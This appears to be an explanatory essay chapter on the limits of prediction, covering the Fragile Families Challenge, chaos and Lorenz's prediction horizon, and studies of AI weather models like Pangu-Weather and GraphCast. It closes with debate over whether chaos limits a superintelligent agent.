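Another way to look for the limit of predictive accuracy is to give many people the same data and see whether any method predicts much better than the others. Matthew Salganik and colleagues did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. They used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, with 4,242 families and almost 13,000 variables from birth to age 9. Participants received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict them for the other half.

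Many of the 160 participating teams used complex machine-learning methods. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by the share of variation they explained, which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well.

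The low scores have at least three possible explanations. The outcomes may depend heavily on chance, as when a parent loses a job because a factory burns down. The survey may also have missed facts that mattered, such as help from a particular teacher. Or the teams may have had too little data to find the patterns. A pattern that affects 1% of families would appear in only about 21 of the roughly 2,100 families they had to learn from, and thousands of other variables could match it by accident.

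If there was too little data, the same methods should do better with more families. If the survey left out important facts, adding them should help. If chance is the main cause, neither change would help much. The simple regression's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because complex methods lose their advantage in all three cases.

To separate the causes for language models, researchers could similarly give a forecaster more time to reason about a fixed set of documents, then give it more documents without the extra time. If only the extra documents improved its Brier score, missing evidence would be the likelier limit. If neither change helped, the forecaster might be near the floor, or it might have a weakness that its training never corrected. If another forecaster were more accurate with the same documents, that would show that the first was not near the floor.

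## Weather and the limits of knowing the future

Meteorologists can simulate the same week of weather many times, changing the starting conditions slightly to see how soon the results differ, whereas an election happens only once. Such simulations make weather the best-studied case of a limit on prediction that comes from missing information.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation using numbers from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The two runs agreed at first, but by the second month of simulated weather they no longer resembled each other. In a chaotic system like this one, nearby starting states move apart exponentially until they are as different as two states picked at random.

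A one-line rule behaves the same way. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. Starting from 0.2000 and 0.2001, it gives 0.4000 and 0.4002 after one step, but 0.2000 and 0.6096 after twelve. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step drops one digit of the starting number. Someone who knows the first 30 digits can forecast about 30 steps, and a faster computer wouldn't extend the forecast because it can't supply the 31st digit.

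More generally, a small initial error ε in a chaotic system grows to about ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Let δ be the error at which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run average. Setting ε × e^(λT) = δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε)

Suppose errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day) and a temperature forecast becomes useless once its error reaches 3.2°C.

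| Initial error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 10 days |
| 0.01°C | 17 days |
| 0.0001°C | 30 days |
| 0.0000001°C | 50 days |

Making weather measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days if errors double every two days, or 10 days if they double every day. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same number of days again.

### Why the horizon may be finite

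According to this formula, better measurements bring slow but unlimited gains. In 1969, Lorenz argued that the gains may be limited for the atmosphere, because it contains features of many sizes and errors in the smaller ones grow faster.

Suppose forecasters who measure only features wider than 1,000 km can predict the weather 8 days ahead. Measuring features half as wide might add 4 days, because the remaining errors are smaller and need time to spread to the larger features. But smaller errors also spread faster, so halving the size again might add only 2 days, and the next halving 1 day. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never reaches 16 days, however fine the measurements. These numbers are invented, and the limit exists only if the gains shrink quickly enough. If every halving added 4 days, finer measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely.

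Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that even the largest weather patterns in Lorenz's simplified model of turbulence became unpredictable after about two weeks. They use "butterfly effect" to mean this rapid spread of errors from small scales to large ones, not the ordinary sensitivity of any chaotic system. In more realistic simulations, tiny errors grow fastest in thunderstorms and rain, and within 6 to 12 hours the simulations' clouds no longer match. The errors then spread outwards and eventually alter the large-scale winds.

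Researchers still disagree about how long the limit is. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model. They also cite critics who say that Lorenz's 1969 model omits processes that affect the estimate, a point Lorenz later accepted. In newer simulations, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures assume that small errors behave in the simulation as they would in the real atmosphere.

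Today's forecasts start with errors too large for the butterfly effect to matter much on average. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only if the initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

### What AI weather models have gained

Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of physics on a grid. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reanalysis data, reconstructions of past weather based on observations and a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then use each prediction as the next input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the leading physics-based ones on standard measures up to 10 days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The AI models are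 less reliable for unprecedented extremes.

Both kinds of model start from much the same observations, so the physics-based forecasts had not reached the best accuracy those observations allowed. It is less clear whether AI models also show how far ahead weather is predictable. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested the AI model Pangu-Weather against ICON, a German physics-based model. They started each model from several versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew very fast. In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds across versions only tripled in three days, ending about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results would mean that better measurements could extend the range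 of weather forecasts without limit.

This hardly affects its ordinary forecasts. When the differences between starting conditions were as large as real measurement errors, forecast errors grew at a fairly realistic rate after the first day. Selz and Craig point out that reanalysis data are never accurate enough to show how tiny errors grow, so the network could not have learned this from them.

Larger models did no better. In 2026, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 31 million, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early growth in errors, but in two of them it vanished when the same model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. That growth came from numerical noise, not storms. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about four models that generate many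 possible forecasts, but only one gave clear evidence, because in the other three, errors at scales of about 400 km were already at their maximum at the start. All three studies also used the same starting date.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that leaving small, fast features out of the training data explains both the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts. A network can learn the average effect of those features on the larger ones without picking up their rapidly growing errors. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. One trained on every variable at every time step showed rapid error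 growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off between versions of Pangu-Weather that predict different lengths of time per step. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days. The one-hour version behaved more like ICON when the starting differences were tiny, but its skill lasted only 2 days. Part of that loss may arise because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate.

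Since extra evidence never makes an ideally rational forecaster less accurate on average, the loss is a shortcoming of the networks and their training.

### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tried to extend the horizon by improving the starting state. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and repeated the following steps for 732 starting times in 2020:

1. GraphCast makes a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere.
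2. A program compares the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculates how each number in the starting state affected the error.
3. The program changes the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle begins again. Once two-day forecasts have improved, it moves on to longer ones.

The forecasts' mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, researchers fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days, although the changes to the starting state were only about the size of typical measurement errors.

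None of these was a real forecast, because the second step requires the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. The doubling rule shows how much knowing the later weather helps. Someone who has recorded whether the number was below 0.5 at each of 30 steps can work out the first 30 binary digits of the starting number. With those digits, they can "predict" the same 30 steps almost perfectly, but the digits don't help them predict the next step.

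The forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But anyone who knew the weather up to day 14 could have started an ordinary forecast from that day.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they cannot find such starting states in real time. They claim that the states exist, and they take this as a sign that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days. This follows only if the adjustments corrected real errors in the recorded weather. To check, they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

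A later experiment weakens the inference further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also made small changes to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 forecasts.

| Adjusted in hindsight | Reduction in GraphCast's error over 10 days |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Network weights | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Network weights, separately for each day | 87% |

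Changing the network worked almost as well as changing the starting state, so a large improvement doesn't show that the recorded weather was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result points to a longer limit, and that they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Those changes alone reduced the error in one standard measure, the height of a mid-level pressure surface, by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the improvement probably comes from correcting real errors in the starting state, which suggests that better knowledge of today's weather would still improve forecasts. However, both networks learned from the same reanalysis data and may share its errors.

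### Does an unknowable future cap every agent?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize from weather. They imagine an agent with unlimited thinking power that still obeys the laws of physics. It can't measure anything with perfect precision, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it affects things people care about. Performance on any task that depends on predicting such a system in detail therefore has a limit that greater intelligence can't raise.

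In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Locating the ball a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces.

This part of the argument is sound. In the terms used for the biased coin, it limits even the ideally rational agent. It is less clear how many important tasks this limit affects. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson say it is still unknown whether this chaos carries uncertainty from atoms up to behaviour.

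### Can an agent know its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that agents face a second limit, because they can't always work out how far ahead they can predict. He assumes that:

- the environment follows a fixed rule without chance, and λ is positive;
- the agent knows the starting state only to a finite precision ε, and its prediction error grows at least as fast as C × ε × e^(λt), where C is a constant;
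- the agent reasons by a computable procedure that never contradicts itself and can express arithmetic.

The agent's horizon is the longest time for which its error stays below a tolerance δ, whatever the starting state. Ganguly claims that no such agent can compute its horizon for arbitrary environments of this kind. He only sketches a proof, which appeals to the halting problem and to Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

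The sketch has a gap. If errors grow at least as fast as Ganguly assumes, they must exceed the tolerance by time (1/λ) × ln(δ/(Cε)). An agent that knew λ and C would only need to check times up to that point, whereas the halting problem arises when there is no limit on how long a program may run. The proposition may still hold for agents that don't know these constants, but that would need a separate proof.

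Even if the proposition is true, it rules out only a method that works for every environment. An agent can calculate its horizon for the doubling rule by counting the digits it knows. Weather forecasters can get a good estimate of how long forecasts usually stay useful by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened, though this doesn't prove how the next one will turn out. Pangu-Weather shows a more practical danger. Its training data never showed how tiny errors grow, so anyone who used it to estimate the benefit of much better measurements would get the wrong answer.

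Ganguly also suggests that the errors language models make in long chains of reasoning may reflect finite prediction horizons, though he calls this an illustration and not evidence. The running-total task counts against this as a general explanation, because sums aren't chaotic and models made far fewer mistakes when they could write out their reasoning.

### Averages, steering and robust plans

Critics of the general argument mostly accept that chaos limits prediction, but doubt that it limits what an agent can achieve.

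Averages are often predictable even when details aren't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. That kind of average is enough for a solar-power company estimating its yearly output, but not for an airline deciding whether to cancel tomorrow's flights. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable. They add that some systems change their long-run behaviour unpredictably, or settle into different patterns depending on how they start, so even their averages may be unpredictable.

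An agent can also act on a system instead of only watching it. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Suppose a robot can measure its position to within a millimetre, and any error doubles every minute. Without correction, the robot could be a metre off course after ten minutes. If it measures and corrects its position every minute, it stays within about 2 millimetres of its course and needs to predict only one minute ahead.

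For this to work, the agent has to observe the system often enough, be strong enough to correct it, and know what its corrections will do. No agent is strong enough yet to correct the atmosphere, and probably none knows what its corrections would do. Small changes can eventually redirect a storm, but Vonich and Hakim's adjustments worked much better in one model than in another, so a change that looks right in a model might have a different effect in the real atmosphere.

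Another option is to choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that users of an AI system that only answers questions could ask it for plans that work without such predictions. The walker from the first section does this by taking an umbrella, which gives a utility of 5 in any weather. With a perfect forecast, the walker would take the umbrella only when it was going to rain, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Uncertainty therefore lowers the walker's expected utility by 2, and no amount of thought about the same evidence can make up the difference.

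The last reply is that the ceiling on performance may be far above human level. Heninger and Johnson accept this for many tasks. In weather forecasting, the ceiling seems fairly close, since useful forecasts already reach 9 or 10 days and most estimates of the limit for single forecasts are between two and three weeks. In Go, where the rules fully determine the effect of each move, the ceiling turned out to be far above the best professionals.

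The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that limits on prediction wouldn't stop an AI system from outsmarting people, who face the same limits. In a contest, an agent only needs to do better than its rivals. An energy trader whose wind forecasts stay useful two days longer than everyone else's can make money from them, even if nobody will ever forecast the wind two months ahead.
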